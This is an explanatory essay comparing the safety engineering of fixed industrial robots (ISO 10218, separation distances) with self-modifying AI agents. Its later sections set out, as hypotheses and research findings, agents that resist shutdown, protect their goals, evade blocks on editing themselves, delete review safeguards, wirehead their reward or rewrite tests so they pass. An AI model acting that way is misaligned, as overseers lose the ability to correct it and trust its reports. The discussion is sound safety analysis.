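# Robots and General AI Agents: Self-Modification, Autonomy and the Limits of Machine Safety Methods

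## What robots and AI agents are, and what it means for one to change itself

A robot is a machine that moves or handles things in the physical world under the control of a program. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing an action, taking in the result and choosing again. An agent is general if its designers did not fix its range of tasks in advance. Today's agents usually consist of a large language model and a scaffold. The model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and keeps the cycle of actions and results going.

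Engineers usually make a robot safe by testing a particular design and then leaving it unchanged. This works because the robot's program and abilities change only when an identified person changes them. Some AI agents, however, can write new tools for themselves, edit the program that runs them and in some cases retrain their own model, so the agent in use may differ from the one that passed the test.

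Researchers disagree about how much self-modification matters. Some think it makes agents different in kind from robots, some think the difference is one of degree that engineering can handle, and others think having a body matters more for safety than self-modification does. They disagree partly because "robot", "agent" and "autonomous" each have more than one meaning. The practical question is which safety methods designed for machines that don't change themselves still work on machines that do.

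### Robots and agents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out an official vocabulary for robotics in standard 8373, whose third edition is *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). A later draft, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that motors or other powered parts produce the motion. The control system counts as part of the robot. ISO classifies an arm that a person steers remotely as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

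The same draft defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Autonomy in this sense concerns how a machine carries out an intended task, regardless of who chose the task.

ISO also distinguishes two programs inside a robot. The task program contains the motions for one specific job. A task programmer prepares it, and an operator, defined as a designated person, may change it. The control program defines what the robot is capable of, and according to a note to the definition, it "can only be modified thereafter by the manufacturer", meaning after installation. This describes a fixed machine, because a known person or firm makes every change.

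Roboticists define "robot" less consistently than their standard does. In Robohub's roundtable *Why is it so difficult to define ‘robot’?* (2016), the roboticist Alan Winfield called robotics "the physically substantiated bit of AI", while Andra Keay had concluded that any definition depends on the field and the stage of the technology. Of 78 readers who answered a survey, 92% agreed that industrial arms are robots and 89% that Roomba vacuum cleaners are, while 65% agreed that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is not. The sample was small and self-selected, but people ordinarily seem to use the word for machines with a physical body.

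Computer scientists have also tried to define "agent" by asking how software agents differ from programs in general. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten existing definitions and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and it stops after one run. A thermostat passes, since it senses the temperature, switches the heating and then senses a warmer room. Franklin and Graesser accept that result and put the thermostat at the very bottom of the scale. For software, they count goals "designed in by some other agent", such as a programmer, as the agent's own agenda.

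Most robots are agents under this definition. *On autonomous robots* (Bekey, 1998) treats autonomous robots as the best examples of intelligent agents. Bekey says they differ from software agents because they are embodied: they have mass and inertia, they can push on other objects, and their parts rub and break. Robots and agents are therefore overlapping classes. A robot vacuum cleaner is both, while a program that repairs other programs is only an agent. Some robots may hardly be agents. For example, a factory arm that replays a list of positions without sensing its surroundings fits Franklin and Graesser's definition poorly.

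In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency by this measure, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a little. They also observe that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents. A passenger names the destination of a driverless car, and an engineer tells a coding agent what to build. By learning, they mean only revising expectations after a surprise, which a system could do without changing its own program.

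### A box-stacking arm and a coding agent

Two examples show the contrast. One is a robot arm that stacks boxes in a factory cell, a work area with barriers or sensors around it. A task programmer has entered the positions where the arm picks up and sets down each box, and an operator starts and stops the arm. A camera may let the arm correct its aim when a box arrives crooked, which ISO calls sensory control. For the arm to stack barrels instead, someone has to write a new task program and probably fit a new gripper.

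The other is a coding agent with access to a computer's command line, the text interface for giving instructions to the operating system. A user asks the agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output to the model, and the model proposes the next command.

Software agents of this general type existed in the 1990s. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, which ran in a Unix file system, moved between directories compressing and backing up files, and paused when the computer was busy. Programmers wrote each of those behaviours. A present-day coding agent can write a routine that nobody gave it, save it and use it again later. If its permissions allow, the agent can also use the command line to access its own files, including its notes, the instructions it reads at the start of each job and the code of its scaffold.

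### Four properties that come apart

Having a body, autonomy, generality and self-modification are separate properties, but writers and standards bodies often conflate them. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digital transformation, lists several definitions of autonomy. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terms, calls a system autonomous if it can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the German engineering academy acatech both assume that the goal comes from outside the system. A driverless taxi that takes a passenger to the address she gave is autonomous under their definitions, but not under a strict reading of ISO/IEC 22989. That reading makes a kind of self-change part of autonomy. The robotics vocabulary defines autonomy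 as carrying out a task without human intervention, and keeping to that definition leaves self-change as a separate question.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, memory, tools or scaffold. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. A product that changes because its manufacturer retrains the model and sends out an update has not modified itself. Capability extension is a looser notion, in which a system gains an ability it lacked, whether or not its weights change. For example, a coding agent that installs a program for reading scanned documents has extended its capabilities without changing its model.

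| System | Body | Autonomy | Generality | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Yes | Within its task program | Low; people can reprogram it for other jobs | None |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Cleans, starts and stops without help | Low | Slight: it saves a map of the room |
| Self-driving car | Yes | High, once a passenger names the destination | Low: it drives | Usually none; the developer issues updates |
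| Chatbot | No | Low: it answers when a person writes | High, within conversation | None, unless it keeps notes between conversations |
| Coding agent | No | High, over many steps | High, for work on a computer | Possible, if it can write to its own files |
| Robot driven by a general model | Yes | Varies with the task | Higher than other robots | Possible, if it can store new skills |

A system's entry in one column of the table does not predict its entry in another. A chatbot is general but typically changes nothing about itself, while a robot vacuum cleaner is narrow but makes a lasting change to its own memory when it stores a map, which alters what it does the next day. Self-modification in the literal sense therefore already exists in household appliances. Self-modification by robots also predates large language models. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*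 (2026) recounts that in 2006 Bongard, Zykov and Lipson demonstrated a robot that continuously inferred a model of its own body shape and used it to recover after damage.

The last row is the least settled. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) mentions embodied agents that use a language model, set their own curriculum and build a library of skills. A well-known example, Voyager, controls a character in the video game Minecraft, not a physical robot.

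### The parts of an agent that can change

"The agent changed itself" is too vague to test, because an agent has several parts. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four. The model is the language model with its weights. The memory is whatever the agent stores about past tasks and reads again later. The tools are the programs and services it can call. The workflow is the order of operations, for example whether a second copy of the model reviews each piece of code before the agent saves it. Shao and colleagues write the four together as θ (theta), so θ stands for the whole agent at one moment. A single formula then describes a change:

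θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

The letter τ (tau) is the trajectory, a record of one task that lists the situations and the agent's actions in order, from start to finish. The letter r is the feedback, which may come from the environment, as when a test passes, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f takes the old agent θ, the trajectory and the feedback, and produces the new agent θ'. The change from θ to θ' may affect anywhere from one to all four of the agent's parts.

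Suppose the coding agent fails twice because dates arrive in an unexpected format. It then writes a short script that converts them, and the tests pass. Here τ is the log of commands and outputs, and r is the passing result. A simple f would save the script and add a line to the agent's notes on when to use it. The new agent has different tools and a different memory, but the same model and workflow. It starts the next task, and the procedure repeats, so a series of tasks produces a series of agents. Designers look for an f that maximizes the total score over all the tasks. The score usually measures performance, so safety counts only if someone has included it in the score.

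The four parts take very different amounts of work to change. Changing the memory can take only one line of text. Changing the model requires training it, and in some systems the model generates practice problems, attempts them and learns from the results.

Read literally, the formula also covers engineers who study the logs each month and retrain the model by hand. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), whose formalism Shao and colleagues build on, rules this out with three conditions. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persistently affect behaviour, and the system must be able to explore or start learning on its own initiative. These conditions depend more on who decides what to learn from and when than on which training algorithm is used.

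By that test, most agents in 2025 were fixed. Gao and colleagues called self-evolution without any human intervention an aspiration, and *EvoTest* (2025), a paper on agents that learn between attempts at a task, described most agents as running on configurations that people design by hand and leave unchanged after deployment. But in the 2026 conference version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues report that users of OpenClaw, an agent program that can work in a person's real email inbox, can now install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which authorise the agent to change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

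### Adapting, learning and changing the rule

A system can respond to experience without modifying itself. The box-stacking arm may correct its aim for a crooked box, and the coding agent may read an error message and try another command. Both adapt within one task, and these adjustments need not last after it ends.

Whether a change persists is a better test of self-modification than when it happens, and it is the test Gao and colleagues use. Surveys of the field sort methods into those that work during a task and those that work between tasks. But *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes in the first group some methods that retrain the model in the middle of a difficult problem, and a change like that could easily outlast the task.

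Among changes that last, the important division is whether the rule for making them stays the same. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put this into formulas. They write π (pi) for the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. A hand-designed agent keeps one π whatever happens. An agent that learns by a fixed rule follows

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

where πₜ is the policy at step t, rₜ is the score that policy earned, and I is the learning rule. The rule I has no time index, because the designers wrote it once and it stays as they wrote it. An agent that can also change the rule follows

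πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

where g is the goal, for instance "solve this class of mathematics problems as accurately as possible". The learning rule now has a time index and appears on both sides. The current rule takes itself as an input and produces the next policy together with the next rule.

In Shao and colleagues' formula, f corresponds to I. Because f acts on θ but is not one of its four parts, the formula as it stands describes learning by a fixed rule. An agent that can edit the code of f belongs to the other case, in which the rule itself can change.

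An outsider can know less about an agent that can change its own learning rule than about one whose rule is fixed. Suppose the coding agent's rule is to keep a new script only if every test passes. It may collect thousands of scripts, most of which nobody has read, but anyone who knows the rule knows that each script passed the tests. Now suppose the agent edits the rule, to save time, so that it keeps any script that runs without crashing. Later scripts are no longer guaranteed to have passed the tests, and the agent might change the rule again. A box-stacking arm that recorded the best grip force for each size of box would also be learning, but by a rule that its engineers set and that it does not change.

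In Yin and colleagues' formula, an agent can rewrite its learning rule, but the goal g and the function that computes the score stay constant, since neither has a time index. Whether a real agent could change them depends on how its builders set up files and permissions. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a more recent design along the same lines. It combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the improvements in one program, and the agent can edit all of it.

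### Open-endedness

Self-changing agents are often claimed to be "open-ended", which roughly means that they can keep producing new and useful abilities without a preset limit. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the term precisely in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or successive versions of an agent, and an observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

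Both conditions use a quantity ℓ(t, T), the error that the observer makes in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts. Novelty requires that for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error:

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stops studying will therefore always meet something harder to predict further on. Learnability requires that for any artifact T, an observer who has seen more of the history, up to t′ instead of t, has a smaller expected error:

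E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Studying the past has to help.

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. An observer can learn the statistics of the noise, but after that nothing is new, so the television fails the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching it to an arbitrary new channel, there is plenty of novelty, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it fails the learnability condition. Likewise, the coding agent can modify itself without being open-ended. A thousand near-copies of its date converter would not be novel, and a thousand scripts would not be learnable if they were so tangled that reading the first nine hundred did not help with the rest.

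Generality is also separate from open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it plays only Go, because its successive versions kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that the players could learn from. In 2024 they argued that a large model trained on a fixed dataset is general but not open-ended, since an observer who had modelled the dataset would eventually stop being surprised. They conceded that periodic retraining, and the way a model's output depends on the text it receives, weaken this argument. The argument is weaker still for an agent that acts, sees results and saves what it learned. Sheth and colleagues, who adopt the same definition, place systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with agents that have memory or modify themselves somewhere along it.

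Because the definition depends on an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. An aircraft designer might find a stream of new aircraft designs both surprising and instructive, while a mouse could learn nothing from them. For safety, the observers who matter are people. If an agent's products grow too complex for its overseers to learn from, the agent is no longer open-ended for them, and Hughes and colleagues note that the overseers can then no longer give informed oversight.

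The conditions also apply over unlimited time, which no experiment can cover. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve a growing variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the size of its neural network were limited.

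## How a machine that stays the same is made safe

The box-stacking arm is among the least open-ended machines possible, and safety engineers depend on that when they work out what could go wrong, build in protection and test the result.

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot alone and is mostly for manufacturers. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the task program, the boxes and the safeguards, and is mostly for integrators, the firms that assemble robot cells. The British edition of Part 2, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has the same text as the international one.

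### From a list of hazards to a working cell

The integrator first writes down how the arm will be used, including how heavy the boxes are, how fast they arrive, and who enters the cell and why. This also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed box without stopping the arm.

The integrator then lists the hazards. The arm could hit someone or crush them against the conveyor. The gripper could drop a box when the power fails. The arm could start again while a technician is still inside. The integrator has to make a new list for each installation, because similar jobs can carry very different risks. BSI contrasts an arm that handles small hot metal bolts with one that handles large boxes of paper tissues.

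The integrator then estimates each risk from how bad the injury would be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often people are near the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs and whether a person could get out of the way. Being crushed against the conveyor would rank high if an operator stands there several times a shift, while a falling empty carton would rank low. These estimates rely heavily on judgement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 43.8% of the reported implementation problems concerned the risk assessment, which integrators find slow and largely subjective.

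Engineers reduce the risks in a set order. They first try to remove a hazard through design, for example by leaving a gap beside the conveyor that is too wide to trap anyone. For the hazards that remain, they add guards and safety functions, such as a fence with a gate that stops the arm when it opens. Warnings and training come last, because they work only if people remember them.

Validation means showing that the finished cell meets its requirements. One published test is COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robots that work near people. The tester lets the robot come to a full stop in response to an obstacle, measures the remaining distance and compares it with the distance required in the risk assessment.

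The integrator has to assess the risks again after a later change to the safety arrangements, which is expensive enough to discourage changes. Bajrami and colleagues wanted to try a new way of setting safety zones in working factories but could recruit only two companies. Both were reluctant to alter arrangements that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change meant a new risk assessment.

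### Stops, speed limits and separate hardware

ISO distinguishes three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button, and the arm stays off until someone deliberately resets it. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for instance when a worker opens the gate or steps into an area that a scanner watches. A normal stop is the ordinary end of a job. A cell usually has both emergency and protective stops, because the first relies on a person noticing the danger and the second on a sensor detecting it.

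An arm without power may sag or drop its load, so some stops leave the power on. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brakes the arm under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brakes the arm and leaves the power on. Because a powered arm could move again, another safety function, called monitored standstill, checks that it stays still.

Speed limits protect people when they have to be close to the arm. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the operating modes include automatic running and manual control at reduced speed, and the mode selector should lock in each position. A technician teaching the arm a new stacking pattern can therefore lock it in the slow mode and keep the key.

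The program that plans the arm's movements should not be the only thing that enforces these limits. It is complicated, people change it often, and a single fault in it could both cause a dangerous movement and disable the stop. Engineers therefore give the safety functions their own sensors and controllers, or at least a separate part of the robot's control system. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes external observer systems that monitor the distance between robot and person.

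*Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a robot that uses this separation. Its motion planner predicts where a person will go and looks for paths that avoid slowdowns. A separate safety controller lowers the speed limit as the person gets closer and stops the robot if the gap becomes too small. If the planner predicts badly, the robot loses time, but the safety controller still enforces the limit.

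Safety hardware also has a reliability rating, usually a performance level (PL), which runs from a to e, or a safety integrity level (SIL). Both depend largely on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. PL d and SIL 2 both mean less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous running. The rating covers only faults in the equipment, so a perfectly reliable scanner still fails to protect people if the integrator has drawn its boundary too close to the arm.

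### How far away a person has to be

In a cell without a fence, a laser scanner can watch two areas of floor around the arm. When someone enters the outer area the arm slows down, and when someone enters the inner area it stops. This is called speed and separation monitoring. The inner boundary has to be at least as far out as the protective separation distance, which ISO defined in its technical specification 15066 of 2016 as the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part. For constant speeds, a simplified form is:

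S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + d + C + Z

Here vₕ is the speed at which the person approaches. If the system does not measure it, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Tᵣ is the reaction time between the scanner detecting someone and the brakes engaging, and Tₛ is the time the arm then takes to stop. The arm's speed is vᵣ, and d is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for the part of the body that may get past the boundary before the scanner detects it. Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the arm. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the same formula from the specification but lists the two measurement errors in Z separately.

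The numbers below are illustrative. The arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s. The last column shows the same arm at twice the speed, with the same brakes.

| Part of the formula | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Arm's travel before braking, vᵣTᵣ | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm's travel while braking, d | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
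| Allowances, C + Z | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance, S | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the stopping time and quadruples the braking distance, so a boundary at 1.19 m is more than a metre too close. If a person walks straight towards the arm while it swings straight towards them, they collide about 0.36 s after the scanner detects the person, leaving the allowances aside. This happens even though the scanner and brakes work exactly as they did in the validation test. The arm is still moving at roughly 1.1 m/s when it hits the person, faster than it ever moved before the change.

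Published examples also show how much the required separation distance depends on the assumed stopping time and distance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 0.4 s to stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m for a UR10e arm at 5 m/s, before allowances for the sensor. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 s and 0.05 m, but an arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s would travel 0.25 m, so the result looks too optimistic.

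Bajrami and colleagues point out that a large protective area stops the arm even for people who are only walking past, while a smaller one causes fewer stops but forces the arm to run slower or brake harder. They recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed the recordings against different boundaries. In one cell, they could reduce the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across two cells, although confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing the full data.

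### What the 2025 revision changed

According to Nelson Shea (2025) in *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She led the working group behind the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She explains that many of the requirements were already implied in 2011 and that the new edition states them outright, so the change is somewhat smaller than the increase in number.

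*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the two editions in detail. Some of the added functions apply to the arm's contributions to the separation distance, S. One monitors the arm's speed, and others limit its stopping time and stopping distance. If the integrator sets the speed limit at 1 m/s and a programmer later doubles the speed in the task program, the arm stops instead of running with a safety zone that is too small.

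That protection lasts only while the limits stay the same. The revised Part 1 therefore has rules for setting safety parameters, including checksums, which are short codes computed from the settings. If someone alters a setting, the code no longer matches. A new section on cybersecurity also requires manufacturers to assess threats and, where a threat could affect safety, to take measures such as checking who is logging in.

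Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s, and their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All others are Class II and need PL d and SIL 2, the level the 2011 edition set for every robot. In Part 2, the required level depends on the risk each safety function addresses, as the sensor maker SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains.

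The revision also incorporates most of technical specification 15066, and Part 2 now has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. ISO has stopped using the term "collaborative robot". In its view, only an application, not a robot by itself, can be validated as safe for people to work alongside, since a gentle arm is dangerous when it holds a knife. European standards bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

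The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years. Neither part of the standard lists machine learning or self-modification among its main changes.

### Five assumptions

This method works because certain things are true of an ordinary robot. Engineers seldom need to spell them out.

1. People can list what the machine is able to do. A hazard that nobody has thought of gets no safeguard. ISO (2025) limits Part 1 to hazards that arise in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. For an arm with a known reach, speed and gripper, that covers most of what could happen.

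2. The machine that runs is the machine that engineers tested. The test of the 1.19 m boundary was sound, but it applied to an arm that moved at 1 m/s.

3. The safeguards lie outside the machine's reach. The stacking program cannot move the scanner, release the brakes or rewrite the safety settings. Some safety functions sit inside the robot's own controller, so "outside" here means beyond the control of the program that chooses the movements.

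4. The machine is in one place and people can stop it there. The arm is bolted to the floor with an emergency stop button nearby, and once it stops, nothing it started carries on elsewhere. ISO leaves the hazards of a robot that drives around on a mobile platform out of Part 1.

5. Someone accountable makes every change. This may be the manufacturer, the integrator or the factory's own engineer. Nelson Shea stresses that a company that buys parts and assembles its own cell takes on the duties in Part 2 as well.

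The fifth assumption supports the second. Robots change over their working lives, and each change makes the last test out of date, but the person who made the change knows about it and can have the cell tested again before it restarts. When an agent writes itself a new tool in the middle of a task, there may be nobody who knows about the change and can have the agent tested again before it continues.

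### Robots that already strain the assumptions

After a software update, the machine in use may differ from the one that was tested. Suppose the manufacturer sends out a new control program that brakes more gently to spare the gears, and the stopping time of the example arm rises from 0.3 s to 0.4 s. The required distance grows from 1.19 m to 1.40 m, although nobody has touched the cell. The person accountable for the change works for another company and may not know where this factory's scanner boundary is. If the integrator had set a limit on stopping time, it would help. Otherwise the factory has to learn of the update, understand that it affects braking and reassess the cell. European machinery law has started to address the harder case of machines whose behaviour evolves by itself.

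The first assumption is harder to defend for learned perception, in which a neural network trained on images finds people in a camera picture. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a processor will break, but a neural network can miss a person while every component is working. The cause might be an unusual posture or a reflective jacket, and nobody can list all such situations in advance.

A laser scanner only registers that something has entered an area. Svarny and colleagues used a camera and a network called OpenPose to locate separate parts of the body, so that their robot could slow down when a hand came near and stop only for the head. This arrangement performed best of those they tried. But the network also reported people who weren't there, and the researchers discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.6. This threshold may discard some real people too. They stated that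 their system was not safety-rated and that use in industry would depend on components that were.

Seven years later, Bajrami and colleagues used a lighter version of the same network in working factories but kept it separate from the safety functions. Their camera only collects data for a proposed boundary, which a safety engineer reviews. The laser scanner still protects people whether or not the camera detects them. The two companies would have allowed the camera into their cells only under these conditions.

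## The view that self-modification is a difference in kind

In a robot cell, engineers decide which parts can influence which others, and nothing in the cell can change that decision. Some researchers doubt that anyone can maintain such an arrangement around an agent that rewrites itself. They think people can infer little about a machine's later behaviour from having tested and guarded it if the machine can change what they tested and guarded.

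The case for this view combines two claims that rest on different evidence. The first is that self-modification makes tests and lists of hazards out of date, whatever the agent's goals. The second, which is older and more disputed, is that a capable agent with a goal would have reasons to improve itself, to keep that goal and to stop people from switching it off.

### From better machines to protected goals

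The statistician I. J. Good made the argument early, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design an even better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that people should therefore give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

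*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gives the better-known version, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The earlier steps of the argument do not guarantee that docility. Good still favoured building the machine, and his essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

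Good's machines improve their successors because people assign them that task. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a goal-seeking system would tend to improve itself without being told to. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, explains the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. The robot picks the actions that best serve its goal of winning at chess. If it can change its own program, switching to a faster algorithm is very valuable because it will help in every later game. But an edit that accidentally changed the goal would do damage in every later game, judged by its present goal. The robot therefore has reason to study itself before editing, to state its goal explicitly and to protect that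 statement. It also has reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off.

Omohundro did not expect simple prohibitions to work. If designers blocked access to the program's code, a capable system would treat the block as one more obstacle to its goal. If they made it averse to editing itself, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer on top of its code and edit only that. He allowed a few exceptions to the rule that systems protect their goals from change. For example, a system might deter attackers by adding a taste for revenge to its goals and revealing it, even though taking revenge would use up resources.

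The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a general form of this argument. His instrumental convergence thesis, as summarized in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up Good's argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, describes machines that improve themselves and then, because they are cleverer, notice further improvements.

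Together, these arguments imply that a mistake in an agent's goal could persist while its abilities grow. By contrast, a box-stacking arm with a mistake in its program gets no stronger or faster, and does nothing to stop an engineer from fixing it.

### The coding agent and the first three assumptions

The safety method for robots assumes that people can list what the machine can do, that the machine in use is the same as the one they tested, and that it cannot alter its safeguards. All three assumptions are doubtful for the coding agent in the earlier example, even though it is not ultraintelligent.

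The abilities of an agent with a command line are hard to list because it can write a program to do anything a program can do on that computer. It can also combine its tools. With 20 saved scripts, there are 6,840 ways to run three different ones in order, and with 30 there are 24,360. Most of these sequences would be pointless or harmless, but nobody will have gone through them to find the exceptions. Tight permissions shorten the list considerably, but they also remove much of what makes the agent useful.

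An agent may change its own scripts and notes after it passes its tests. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, say that most current safety methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, certify an agent only as it was when tested. They describe an agent at a given moment by five things: what it can represent, how it learns from new evidence, which edits to itself it accepts, what it remembers and what it counts as reward. Current methods mostly work on the memory and the reward. An agent that can edit the other three could keep passing its tests while people's corrections have less and less effect on it.

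Wang and colleagues therefore want a safe agent to be "teachable", meaning that it can still absorb new instructions and corrections after any series of permitted edits. To illustrate the danger, they trained two copies of a small program that classifies artificial data, stopping one at a fixed budget and letting the other continue. The copies reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%, but the one that trained longer gained about 12% less from the same correction. This is weak evidence, because the gains of 0.0050 and 0.0044 each had a reported spread of more than 0.003, and neither copy rewrote itself. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy and present their contribution as mainly conceptual.

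The safeguards around a coding agent are often software too. An instruction to have each new script reviewed may be in a file the agent can edit, and the agent could delete it just to save time, as it could loosen its rule about passing tests. If it also had the incentives that Omohundro describes, it might look for safeguards it could edit, and protecting one file would not be enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that a check on self-edits must be outside what the agent can edit or have equally strong protection.

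Other recent writers draw practical conclusions from similar worries. Sheth and colleagues (2025) want safety work on open-ended agents done before the agents are deployed. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue against developing fully autonomous agents at all.

### Three ways to value a change to oneself

Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals depends on how an agent evaluates its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. Their agents have a utility function u, a rule that gives each possible history a score. An agent chooses the action with the highest expected total:

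V = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories up to each later step, E is the average over what might happen, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later scores less weight. For an agent that can edit itself, the formula doesn't specify whether the agent applies its present u or the u it will have at each later step. It also doesn't specify whether the agent predicts the future as if it will go on behaving as it does now, or accounts for how an edit will change its behaviour.

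Suppose the coding agent's u gives one point for each program it repairs, and it expects to repair 80 of the next 100. It could replace u with a rule that gives a point for every program, repaired or not. It would then have no reason to repair anything, so assume it repairs none. The table ignores γ.

| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its behaviour from | Total without the edit | Total with the edit | Choice |
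|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future u | Either | 80 | 100 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | Its present u | Its present way of acting | 80 | 80 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present u | Its future way of acting | 80 | 0 | Rejects the edit |

Everitt and colleagues prove each result in general. For the hedonistic agent, giving itself the maximum score forever is an optimal policy. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive so that it can keep receiving that score. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent only makes edits that leave its later actions just as good by its original standard. Its designers don't have to penalize self-modification to get this result, and the agent could still rewrite its code to run faster.

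*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof that an agent would not change its utility function, but that proof assumed the agent edits itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' result covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

The result is limited for coding agents because it assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do, and because it covers changes to the scoring rule but not to the evidence the rule receives. A realistic agent that scores itself by whether tests pass would leave the rule alone but might still rewrite the tests so that they pass.

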